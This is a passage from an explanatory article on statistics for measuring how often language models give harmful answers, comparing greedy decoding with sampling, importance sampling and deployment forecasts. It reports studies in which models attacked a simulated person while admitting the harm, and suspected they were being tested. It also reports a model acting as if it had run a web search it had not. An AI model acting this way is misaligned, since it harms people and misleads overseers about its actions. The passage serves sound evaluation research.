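The simulation may also have affected the rates. Anthropic's newer models suspected that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models' lower rates reflect better alignment. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, so it might behave differently in a real setting.

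### Does wording matter more than sampling?

One objection to all these measurements is that a model's answers may depend more on a question's wording than on random sampling. A thousand samples would then give a precise rate for one wording, but another wording might give a very different rate. Gupta and colleagues similarly write that models' outputs often follow cues in the prompt rather than stable convictions.

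There is good evidence that context can greatly change how often a model gives misaligned answers. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put eight examples of harmful financial advice in the prompt before asking unrelated questions. Of the scored answers, 32.4% were misaligned when the examples appeared as demonstrations of how to answer, compared with 0.7% when the same content appeared as documents.

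The study's confidence interval also suggests that sampling is the smaller source of uncertainty. Each framing had 640 answers, one to each of 64 questions for each of ten sets of examples. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval for the difference between the framings would extend less than 4 percentage points either way. The study's interval, which allows for differences between questions and between sets of examples, is about three times as wide, from 19.8 to 41.1 points. Sampling more answers to the same prompts would do little to narrow it.

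The language of a question can also affect the opinions a model expresses. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* reports that changing the prompt's language steered opinions towards those of that language's speakers in more than 82% of 240 cases.

Entropy lets us separate the effect of wording from that of sampling. Suppose one model agrees with a statement 90% of the time under one wording and 10% under another, while a second model agrees 50% of the time under both. Averaged over the two wordings, each model agrees half the time, so its answers have an entropy of 1 bit. For the first model, 0.53 bits come from the wording and 0.47 from sampling. For the second, the whole bit comes from sampling.

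Greedy decoding would make the wording-sensitive model look firmly in favour under one wording and firmly against under the other. The evenly divided model would also seem to have a firm opinion, although it has none. Scherrer and colleagues found that some models seemed uncertain even in scenarios with an obvious right answer because their choices were sensitive to the wording of the question.

The objection is a good reason not to treat a rate from one wording as a model's value, but it doesn't favour greedy answers, which also depend on the wording and don't show the rate. If a model's rates change unpredictably with each wording, it may have no stable value on that question, but a tester can establish this only by sampling answers to several wordings.

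Some tendencies also persist when the prompt changes. In the AISI replays, the clarifications changed Mythos 5's answers about the attack but not how often it attacked. The models' answers were more sensitive to wording. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of seven models often answered yes and attacked anyway. They found clear evidence of a mismatch between answers and actions in only three models when they asked whether the maintainer was real.

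Comparisons between models can be more stable than the rates. The three models fine-tuned by Haseeb and Tahir had much higher misalignment rates on the nine questions than on the 168, but on both sets the finance model had the highest rate and the medical model the lowest.

A tendency can persist across questions and still be easy to train away. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) sampled 50 answers to each of eight questions at a temperature of 1 and found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on 40 examples sharply reduced its misalignment. The study suggests that emergent misalignment may be a brittle, surface-level effect that depends on the training data. But anyone who used the model before that fine-tuning would have received misaligned answers at the measured rate.

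## When is one greedy answer enough?

One greedy answer is enough when the product decodes greedily. It can also be enough when a tester only wants to know what a model usually does, because alignment training often leaves a model with few plausible ways to begin an answer. A tester can't use one greedy answer to measure how often the model does something else.

### How alignment training narrows the choices

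The branching factor is the effective number of plausible next tokens per step. Yang and colleagues calculate it from the average entropy per token:

branching factor = 2^(average entropy per token, in bits)

A fair six-sided die has an entropy of 2.58 bits and so a branching factor of 6. A coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 has an entropy of 0.97 bits and a branching factor of 1.96. A model with a branching factor of B over n tokens has the same uncertainty as a choice among Bⁿ equally likely texts.

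Yang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per prompt from Llama models with and without alignment training, on tasks including exam questions, news articles and short stories. The branching factor of the alignment-trained models was typically 2 to 5 times lower, and at the start of an answer it could be 1.2, compared with 12 for the base model. Alignment training affected the branching factor more than the model's size, its generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

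Decoding settings matter less when the branching factor is low because they can only move probability between possible next tokens. With 12 equally likely tokens, a sampled token differs from the greedy one 11 times out of 12. With a branching factor of 1.2, such as two tokens at 95.5% and 4.5%, it differs about once in 22 steps.

To test this, Yang and colleagues gave five models science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and had them reason before answering. The table compares the usual settings (a temperature of 0.6 and top-p truncation at 0.9) with plain sampling.

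| Model | Branching factor | Accuracy, usual settings | Accuracy, plain sampling | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1.28 | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3% |
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 1.31 | 78.0% | 63.5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1.23 | 66.3% | 59.7% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.31 | 63.0% | 50.5% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 1.35 | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31% |

At each size, the base model lost the most accuracy. Yang and colleagues conclude that alignment-trained models typically lose less than 10%, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost twice that. It had the same branching factor as the 70-billion-parameter base model and lost about as much. Every setting in this experiment involved sampling, so the results don't show whether greedy answers would have scored the same.

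Alignment training seems to achieve much of this by changing a few words. When Yang and colleagues let a small alignment-trained model supply occasional words to a large base model, the base model's branching factor fell. They suggest that the base model already contains low-branching continuations and that alignment training steers it towards them with stock phrases such as "Sure".

The choices usually narrow further as an answer continues, but surprises can widen them again. In a simulated agent task, Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor at the next step was higher when they told models that an event had invalidated part of their plan than when they said everything was going as expected. The effect was smaller in heavily aligned models. One greedy run is therefore probably a weaker guide to an agent that meets surprises than to a chatbot that answers a single question.

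### What a narrow opening guarantees

The average surprise at a step can't be lower than the surprise of the most probable token. It follows that, at any single step,

probability of the top token ≥ 1 ÷ branching factor

With a branching factor of 1.2, the top token has a probability of at least 83%. Yang and colleagues calculated entropy after top-p truncation at 0.9, so in the model's full distribution the top token's probability is at least 0.9 × 83%, or 75%. This is well above half, so if the first token determines whether the model refuses or complies, the greedy answer must show the majority behaviour.

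This is a good reason to trust greedy answers on many prompts, but not all, because the published branching factors are averages over prompts. Nine prompts with a branching factor of 1 and one with a branching factor of 3 also average 1.2. On the tenth prompt, the top token's probability could be as low as about a third, so the greedy answer might not show the majority behaviour. Borderline requests are the most likely to have openings divided like this, and the study's main tasks didn't test refusal.

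Truncation also removes rare behaviour from the measurement. If the most likely first token has a probability of 0.92, truncation at 0.9 keeps only that token, so the branching factor at that step is exactly 1. Yet 8% of samples drawn without truncation start with a different token, which is a high rate if those answers are harmful.

### Different wording or different behaviour?

Even with a branching factor of 1.2, a 200-token answer has about 7 × 10¹⁵ effective wordings (1.2 to the power of 200). If every step were a choice between two tokens at 95.5% and 4.5%, a sample would match the whole greedy answer about once in 10,000 tries. Users of a product that samples will therefore almost never read the exact greedy text. The greedy answer can still represent what they read if the other wordings show the same behaviour.

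We can't tell from the branching factor whether a model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes complies. At a branching factor of 1.2, a 200-token answer has a total entropy of about 53 bits, and the choice between refusing and complying can account for at most one of them. Suppose a model always refuses, so all 53 bits come from phrasing. If it started to comply half the time, with equally varied phrasing, its branching factor would rise from 1.200 to 1.204. If it complied 1% of the time, its branching factor would be 1.2003. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the branching factor doesn't account for meaning, and that a single average can hide important differences between distributions.

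A tester has to read or label several answers to the same request to find out whether they differ in behaviour. On some sets of harmful requests, the answers rarely differ, as Howard and colleagues found with Llama-3.1-8B, but they learned this from sampled answers, not from the greedy ones.

### Greedy and sampled scores on ordinary tasks

Greedy decoding has a good record on tests of ability. Song and colleagues compared it with plain sampling on seven benchmarks, drawing between 16 and 128 samples for each question. On the six benchmarks where they tested all seven models, the greedy score was higher than the average sampled score in 32 of 42 comparisons. These are the results for three of the models, with the greedy score first:

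| Benchmark | Task | GPT-4-Turbo | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | Simple open-ended requests | 49.6 / 50.1 | 26.8 / 29.2 | 18.2 / 19.1 |
| Arena-Hard | Hard technical requests | 80.1 / 75.2 | 23.5 / 18.4 | 23.7 / 16.1 |
| MixEval | Short factual answers | 89.2 / 88.8 | 74.6 / 72.5 | 76.2 / 76.2 |
| MMLU-Redux | Multiple-choice exam | 82.6 / 82.4 | 47.8 / 50.7 | 64.4 / 61.7 |
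| GSM8K | School mathematics | 84.5 / 83.8 | 67.6 / 64.4 | 83.5 / 72.0 |
| HumanEval | Writing code | 89.6 / 84.1 | 58.5 / 31.8 | 67.7 / 48.2 |

The main exception is AlpacaEval, where every model but Mistral-7B did better with sampling. Song and colleagues suggest this is because AlpacaEval's requests are simpler and half of them ask for information. Llama-3-8B also did better with sampling on MMLU-Redux.

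Greedy decoding and plain sampling gave the closest scores on MixEval and MMLU-Redux, where the possible answers are few or short. The gaps were largest for code, probably because one wrong token can break a program and plain sampling can pick an unlikely token at any step. Typical products sample at a lower temperature, which reduces that risk, so their gaps would be smaller.

The results strongly support using greedy decoding to write code, but they don't show that greedy answers are representative. A tester who saw only the greedy score would think Llama-3-8B solves most of the programming problems, but it solves fewer than a third under plain sampling. The more greedy decoding improves the score, the less accurately that score describes the model's sampled behavior.

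In one of the mathematics questions, for example, a boy's parents have paid $60 for ten karate classes and will not sign him up again if the cost per class he attends is more than $10. He has to attend at least six, so he can miss four. Qwen2-7B got this right under greedy decoding, but 89% of its 128 samples were wrong. Even the greedy answer seems to have been right by luck, because the model calculated that a class costs $6 and then subtracted that price from 10.

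Song and colleagues also tested versions of Llama-3-8B that had further alignment training with DPO and similar methods. After this training, scores on AlpacaEval, MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval varied less from one sampled run to the next. Scores did not vary less for larger models.

However, a model's overall score can be steady even when its individual answers vary. GPT-4-Turbo's score on MMLU-Redux had a standard deviation of only 0.43 points between sampled runs. The standard deviation would be the same if the model had a random 50% chance of answering each of 660 of the 3,000 questions correctly and never varied on the rest, because the random successes and failures would mostly cancel out. One run is enough for a tester who wants the overall score, but it may not be enough for one who wants to know how the model handles a particular question.

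### Regression tests, debugging and products at temperature 0

A regression test repeats a fixed set of prompts after each change to a system, to check that the change hasn't broken anything. Greedy decoding suits this well because, if it is exactly repeatable, any difference in output must come from the change. With sampling, if a prompt has a harm rate of 30% both before and after a change, one sample from each version will give different labels 42% of the time. Exact repeatability also makes debugging easier, because a programmer can reproduce a fault at will. *Stochastic CHAOS* opposes deterministic decoding as a default but calls exact repeatability extremely valuable for debugging, regression tests and some scientific audits.

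A greedy regression test can still miss a change for the worse if the refusal opening becomes less probable but remains the most probable one, as with Booster.

Testers can also get repeatable answers without greedy decoding. SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, has a deterministic mode that lets them attach a seed to each request. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), this makes answers reproducible even at temperatures above 0, though the mode is about 34% slower on average. A tester could store 100 seeds for each prompt and get both a repeatable test and an estimate of how often the model gives a particular answer.

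Some products run at temperature 0, so a greedy test shows what their users receive. Larsen recommends low temperatures where safety is critical, because they make the model's decisions more stable. Averaged across the four models in that study, 7.8% of prompts got more than one label in five greedy runs, compared with 19.4% at temperature 1.

Stability has drawbacks, though. *Stochastic CHAOS* points out that once an attacker finds a prompt that defeats a deterministic system, the prompt will keep working. Greedy decoding also makes many reasoning models loop. A greedy answer shows only how the model responds to the exact wording tested, so a product that runs at temperature 0 still needs tests with many wordings of each request.

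### Why temperature 0 still varies

In practice, greedy decoding often gives different texts for the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If we add 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtract 10²⁰, the computer returns 0, because rounding drops the 0.1. If we subtract 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then add 0.1, it returns 0.1.

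Rounding causes variation only when the order of addition changes. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the fastest way to divide up the sums depends on the batch size, so the result for one user depends on how busy the server is. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one is more probable, and the model then continues from a different token.

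Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 saying Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight saying "New York City". When the researchers kept the order of the sums the same regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, this change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

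How much greedy output varies between runs depends on the model. In Larsen's study, all five greedy runs produced identical text for 73.4% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, but for only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B. Most differences were only in phrasing. The Qwen texts differed on 722 prompts, and the judge's label changed on 72 of these.

The effect on scores can be larger. *Stochastic CHAOS* cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature 0.

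Repeating a greedy test can't replace sampling, because rounding errors change the chosen token only when the top tokens are nearly tied. If a refusal opening has a probability of 0.70 and a compliant one 0.30, greedy decoding will choose the refusal every time, even if server load changes the rounding.

### Repeatable or representative?

A test is repeatable if it gives the same result when someone runs it again. It is representative if the result matches what the model does in use. Larsen's results for Llama 3.1 8B measure repeatability. They show how often the label from one run agreed with the majority label from five runs at the same temperature:

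| Temperature | Agreement of one run with the majority of five |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% |

On this basis, Larsen recommends one answer per prompt for greedy tests and more at higher temperatures. This is sound advice for predicting the result of another greedy test, but the top row compares greedy runs only with other greedy runs.

Suppose a model refuses a request in 70% of samples and complies in 30%. If "I" is its most probable opening and always leads to a refusal, five greedy runs will give five refusals. A single sample will match the majority only 70% of the time. The greedy test is more repeatable here because it leaves out the 30% of answers that comply.

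To check whether greedy answers are representative, a tester needs to compare their labels with those of answers sampled at the product's settings. A prompt passes the strictest version of this check only if nearly all the samples get the same label as the greedy answer.

Sampled tests can be repeatable in a different sense, in that the individual answers change but the rates stay about the same. *Stochastic CHAOS* calls this distributional reproducibility. If the true compliance rate is 30%, two independent tests of 100 answers each will usually give rates within 13 percentage points of each other. With 1,000 answers each, the difference will usually be under 4 points.

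### Can testers still choose temperature 0?

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can decode it greedily, but several leading companies no longer let outside testers set the temperature. The restriction still applies to Anthropic's newest models. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values return an error.

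OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, states that it ignores these settings for Claude Opus 4.7 rather than returning an error. A researcher who asks for temperature 0 through OpenRouter will therefore get an answer at the default settings and could mistakenly report it as greedy. The researcher can check for this by sending the same prompt several times. The greedy answers about Feynman agreed for 102 tokens, so answers that regularly differ within the first few words are probably samples.

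For a model with fixed sampling settings, a test with one answer per prompt is a test with one random draw per prompt.

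## How can the whole distribution of behaviour be measured?

One random draw per prompt reveals little about how a model handles that prompt, but averaging such draws over many prompts gives a good estimate of how often the model misbehaves overall. Testers therefore have to decide which quantity to estimate (the estimand) before they choose how many prompts to use and how many samples to draw for each.

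### What should the test estimate?

The mean rate is the average of the per-prompt rates over all the prompts that users send, so it gives the share of answers that are harmful. A company deciding whether to release a model may instead want to know the chance that it produces even one harmful answer in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the aggregate risk. They also define the worst-query risk, which is the highest per-prompt rate among a given number of prompts, and the behaviour frequency, which is the share of prompts whose rate exceeds a chosen threshold.

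Two invented models with the same mean rate can differ on all the others. Each model answers the same 1,000 prompts once:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Per-prompt rates | 0.1% on every prompt | 100% on one prompt, zero on the rest |
| Mean rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Highest per-prompt rate | 0.1% | 100% |
| Prompts with a rate above one half | none | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 63% | 100% |

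A greedy test would normally find nothing wrong with Model A.

Suppose that users' prompts across a whole deployment are drawn independently from a large population with a mean failure rate of m. The chance of at least one failure in n queries is then 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ, the same formula as for repeated responses to one prompt.

If a model fails at a rate of one in a million queries and receives a million queries a day, it will fail once a day on average. The chance of at least one failure is 63% on any given day and 99.9% over a week. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, the same rate would mean about 2,500 failures a day.

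### Why one sampled answer is unbiased

One sampled answer per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the mean rate, so it is right on average. If a prompt has a harm rate of 30%, a sampled answer adds 0.3 to the total on average, while the greedy answer always adds 0 or always adds 1.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with true-or-false questions. A model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across the questions, so its average score under sampling is 2/3. Under greedy decoding, the model correctly answers every question where that chance is above 1/2, so it scores 3/4. Adding more questions would make the greedy estimate more precise, but would not bring it closer to 2/3.

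Greedy decoding may not even make the score more precise. If the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the greedy and sampled scores both average one half, with a variance of 1/4 per question. Greedy decoding removes the randomness within each question, but it rounds each chance to 0 or 1, which makes the questions differ more from each other. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature.

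### More prompts or more repeats?

The error in an estimated mean rate has two sources: the choice of prompts and the randomness of the answers. With N independent prompts and K answers to each, the variance of the estimate is

(B + W ÷ K) ÷ N

B is the variance of the per-prompt rates. W is the average, across prompts, of the variance of a single answer, which is p(1 − p) for a prompt with rate p. Repeating prompts reduces only W's contribution to the variance of the estimate, while adding new prompts reduces the contributions of both B and W.

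For example, suppose a model has a harm rate of 30% on a tenth of all prompts and zero on the rest, so the mean rate is 3%. Then B is 0.0081 and W is 0.021.

| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Total answers | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 0.98 |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 0.58 |
| 300 | 100 | 30,000 | 0.53 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.31 |

Going from one answer per prompt to ten is worthwhile here if new prompts are hard to get. Going from ten to 100 barely reduces the error, because nearly all the remaining error comes from the choice of prompts. Miller's rule is that further repeats have little effect once W ÷ K is much smaller than B. If the only limit is the total number of answers, one answer to each of many prompts always gives the most precise mean. But it gives no information about the spread between prompts, so a tester who wants per-prompt rates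 needs several answers to each prompt.

Some tests don't need repeated sampling. If the answer is a single token, such as a multiple-choice letter, a tester with access to the model's probabilities can see exactly how often the model would give each answer to a prompt.

The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, but related prompts provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller reports that on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times what the usual formula gave. Rewrites of one harmful request are related in the same way, as are repeated answers to one prompt. A tester who treated the 30,000 answers in the table as independent would report a standard error of 0.10 points, about a fifth of the true figure.

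Comparing two models is easier, because both can answer the same prompts and the tester can subtract one model's rate from the other's on each prompt. If the two models' rates vary equally across prompts and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the part of the variance that comes from the choice of prompts.

### What a run without failures can prove

Suppose a tester samples 300 answers and none is harmful. If the true rate of harmful answers were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is 0.99%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. If none of n sampled answers is harmful, the bound is roughly 3 ÷ n.

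By the same equation, a tester needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 behaviour at least once, and about 3 million for a one-in-a-million behaviour.

The bound applies to different rates depending on where the samples came from. If all 300 are answers to one prompt, it limits the rate of the behaviour on that prompt. If they are single answers to 300 randomly chosen prompts, it limits the mean rate over the population of prompts. If they are ten answers to each of 30 prompts, the simple formula doesn't bound either rate.

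When some of the answers are harmful, Scholten and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson upper bound. It is the rate at which S or fewer harmful answers in n samples would have a probability of only α. It can be calculated as

upper bound = the (1 − α) quantile of the beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and n − S

where a quantile of 0.95, for instance, is the value that has 95% of the distribution below it. For 1,000 samples and 95% confidence:

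| Harmful answers | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.69% |

Each bound could be wrong, so a tester who calculates a 99% bound for each of 313 prompts should expect up to about three of the true rates to lie above their bounds.

Some harms are a matter of degree, such as how much of a secret an answer reveals. For harms scored from 0 to 1, Scholten and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the chance that an answer scores above any chosen level. They take the observed share of answers above that level and add √(ln(1/α) ÷ 2n). With 1,024 samples (n) and 99% confidence (α = 0.01), this adds 4.7 percentage points, so the bound can't go below 4.7% even if no answer leaks anything. The bound is looser than the Clopper–Pearson bound because it holds for every level at once.

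One measure for quick comparisons during development is the mean score plus twice the standard deviation. A model that always reveals 30% of a secret scores 0.30, while one that reveals all of it 30% of the time and nothing otherwise scores 1.22.

Measuring a rare behaviour takes many more samples than seeing it once. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.048% to about 0.18%. Liu and colleagues estimate that reliably measuring a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 answers would take around a million samples, nearly all of them ordinary answers.

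### Importance sampling

Importance sampling saves most of that effort by drawing answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then correcting for the alteration. If P is the probability of an answer under the original model and Q its probability under the altered one, the estimated rate from k answers is

(1 ÷ k) × [the sum of P(answer) ÷ Q(answer) over the harmful answers]

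An answer's weight is P ÷ Q, its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the original model gives harmful answers once in 10,000 tries and the altered model gives them half the time, with every harmful answer 5,000 times as likely as before. Of 500 answers from the altered model, about 250 will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000. Adding those weights gives 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 4.5% of that rate, and sampling the original model directly would take 5 million answers to match it.

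In practice, the reduction in sample size is smaller, because no alteration makes every harmful answer more likely by the same factor. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that importance sampling matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, and its advantage was larger where the behaviour was rarer.

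The estimate is unbiased as long as the altered model can produce every harmful answer the original can, but it can still be wrong most of the time. Suppose half of the original model's harmful probability belongs to a kind of answer that the altered model produces only once in 100,000 tries. A sample of 500 will contain no such answer 99.5% of the time, and the estimate will then be about half the true rate. When one does appear, its weight is 5, and the estimate is about 100 times the true rate. Repeating the procedure a few times would probably give similar estimates, all of them too low.

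Long answers make this worse. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that an answer's weight is the product of the ratios between the two models' probabilities for all its tokens, so modest differences can accumulate. If the probabilities differed by 2% in the same direction at each of 200 tokens, the weight would change by a factor of more than 50.

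Judge errors can also distort the estimate more than in plain sampling. In the example with 500 answers, the altered model refuses half the time and the original nearly always, so refusals have an average weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly labelled a single refusal with that weight as harmful, the error would add 0.4 percentage points to the estimate, which is 40 times the true rate.

Calculating the weights requires the exact probability of each answer under both models. The method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* also requires access to the model's trained parameters. A developer could use it on a closed model, but an outside tester could not.

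### Finding rare answers without altering the model

Liu and colleagues sample all their text from the original model and save effort by varying how many times they continue each unfinished answer. They start many answers at once, pause at set points, and use the model's internal state to group the drafts by how likely they seem to end in the rare behaviour. They then copy drafts in the likelier groups, drop some of the others, and adjust the drafts' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

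Suppose ten of 1,000 drafts look promising. The program could replace those ten with 500 copies that share their 1% of the weight, and keep 500 of the other drafts to share the remaining 99%. If 50 of the promising copies and none of the others end in harmful answers, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is a tenth of 1%, or 0.1%. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the drafts are grouped. Poor grouping only makes it less precise.

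In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use a method that needs only the model's completions. Like Karan and Du's method, it repeatedly rewrites a text from random points, but its rule for accepting a new version favours texts with an extreme value of some score. It corrects for that preference afterwards. They tested it on a small model that writes children's stories, looking for stories that were unusually hard to read. Using about as many tokens as 4.2 million ordinary samples would take, they estimated probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could reach.

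Many of the hardest stories to read were highly repetitive, yet the model gave such texts high probabilities. One repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of the runs, some estimates for the most extreme scores changed by nearly 100%, so they consider those figures right only to the order of magnitude. Small rewrites can also fail to reach a behaviour unlike anything found so far. When Yang, Mittal and colleagues tried the method on events rarer than about one in 100,000, it found none.

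### The same request in other words

All these methods measure one wording of a request at a time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used importance sampling on 309 harmful requests and 25 rewrites of each, written by another model, Grok-3. The rewrites generally kept the meaning and contained no tricks. For one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated harm rate was 5 × 10⁻¹² with the original wording and 300 million times higher, 1.5 × 10⁻³, with the worst rewrite.

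The lower figure is less certain. Confirming it by plain sampling would take hundreds of billions of answers, and importance sampling can underestimate it by missing some kinds of harmful answer. The higher figure corresponds to one harmful answer in about 670, which is easy to check by plain sampling. Plain samples for the rewrites with the highest estimates agreed with those estimates. The worst of 25 rewrites is an extreme case by design, so a typical change of wording would matter less.

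Even so, the example shows how a few wordings can account for most of a mean rate. If half of users sent the original request and half sent the worst rewrite, the mean rate would be 0.075%, practically all of it from the rewrite. A tester who drew a million samples for the original wording alone would almost certainly never see the behaviour.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

A deployment will include prompts worse than any in the test set. Jones and colleagues estimate how much worse from the worst test prompts. They convert each prompt's rate p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that these scores should rise in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of the prompts' rarity. They fit this line and extend it to the number of prompts in the deployment.

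Suppose that one test prompt in 100 has a harm rate of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, for a tenfold increase in rarity. If the line continues, it will shrink by a third again at each further step:

| Prompts at least this bad | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |

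In tests of misuse, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest rate of harmful answers to any single prompt among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes less compute than measuring the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller test that sampled answers repeatedly, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest rate would exceed one half.

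*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* partly fills this gap by using estimated harm rates instead. Estimates from 30% of the rewritten requests predicted the worst rates among the other 70% well. But the researchers split the rewrites at random, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both groups, which would make prediction easier.

The forecasts depend heavily on which ten prompts happen to be the worst in the test set. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test. They also assumed that users would send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did, but people trying to defeat a model's safeguards will change their prompts when they fail.

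### Choosing realistic prompts

The relevance of a mean rate depends on the prompts used to measure it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often randomly generated prompts cause behaviour such as an extremely long answer. A separate model helps generate the prompts, and the test uses greedy decoding throughout, so all the randomness is in the prompts. The results vary substantially with the way the prompts are generated. The paper presents them as a controlled way to compare models, not as estimates of rates in deployment.

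Developers can use real prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), researchers at OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Each prompt gets one sampled answer, and the prompts closely resemble those the new model will receive. The researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared their forecasts with the rates after release.

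The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. The same automated grader labelled the replies before and after release, so the comparison can't reveal misbehaviour that the grader consistently missed.

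Outside testers can do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. Simulations using either source will probably miss very rare failures. A million simulated conversations have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

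### What sampling can't rule out

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, ask whether a model has any harmful answer whose probability exceeds a threshold, rather than how often it gives harmful answers. They search the tree of possible answers for such an answer, but note that failing to find one doesn't guarantee that none exists.

In their conference slides, Lin and colleagues give the example of a request for instructions to make a highly toxic chemical, where the unsafe answer appears at sample 1,431. They conclude that a finite number of samples can never establish safety, which is true if safety means that no harmful answer is possible. But many decisions depend on the rate of harmful answers, and 1,430 refusals in a row would have shown, with 95% confidence, that this rate was below about 0.21%.

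A search for probable harmful texts can miss harmful behaviour that is spread across many improbable answers. Lin and colleagues set their threshold relative to the average probability of sampled answers of the same length. Stock refusals raise that average, and more varied harmful answers may each fall far below it. A tester could therefore search every text above the threshold and find nothing harmful, even if the model complied with harmful requests in a third of samples.

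### What a report should state

A report that gives a harm rate should also give the decoding settings, including the temperature, any truncation and the maximum answer length. If the company that runs the model fixes these settings, the report should say so. It should also state the number of prompts, their source, how many are versions of the same request, and how many answers the tester sampled for each prompt.

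A report should give the spread between prompts as well as the mean. For the invented model with a mean rate of 3%, it might state that 100 answers were sampled for each of 300 prompts at temperature 1, and that 900 of the 30,000 answers were harmful, with a standard error of 0.53 percentage points on the rate. It would also state that 270 prompts had no harmful answers and the other 30 had rates between 20% and 40%. A reader could then work out both the risk to someone who asks once and the risk from someone who keeps trying.

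Finally, the report should give the judge's error rates, measured against human labels on answers from the model being tested. If the judge flags a share f of harmless answers and catches a share d of harmful ones, the corrected rate is

(measured rate − f) ÷ (d − f)

With a false-positive rate f of 0.5% and a detection rate d of 90%, a measured rate of 2% becomes 1.7% after correction. A measured rate of 0.6% becomes 0.11%, but it would become zero if f were really 0.6%.
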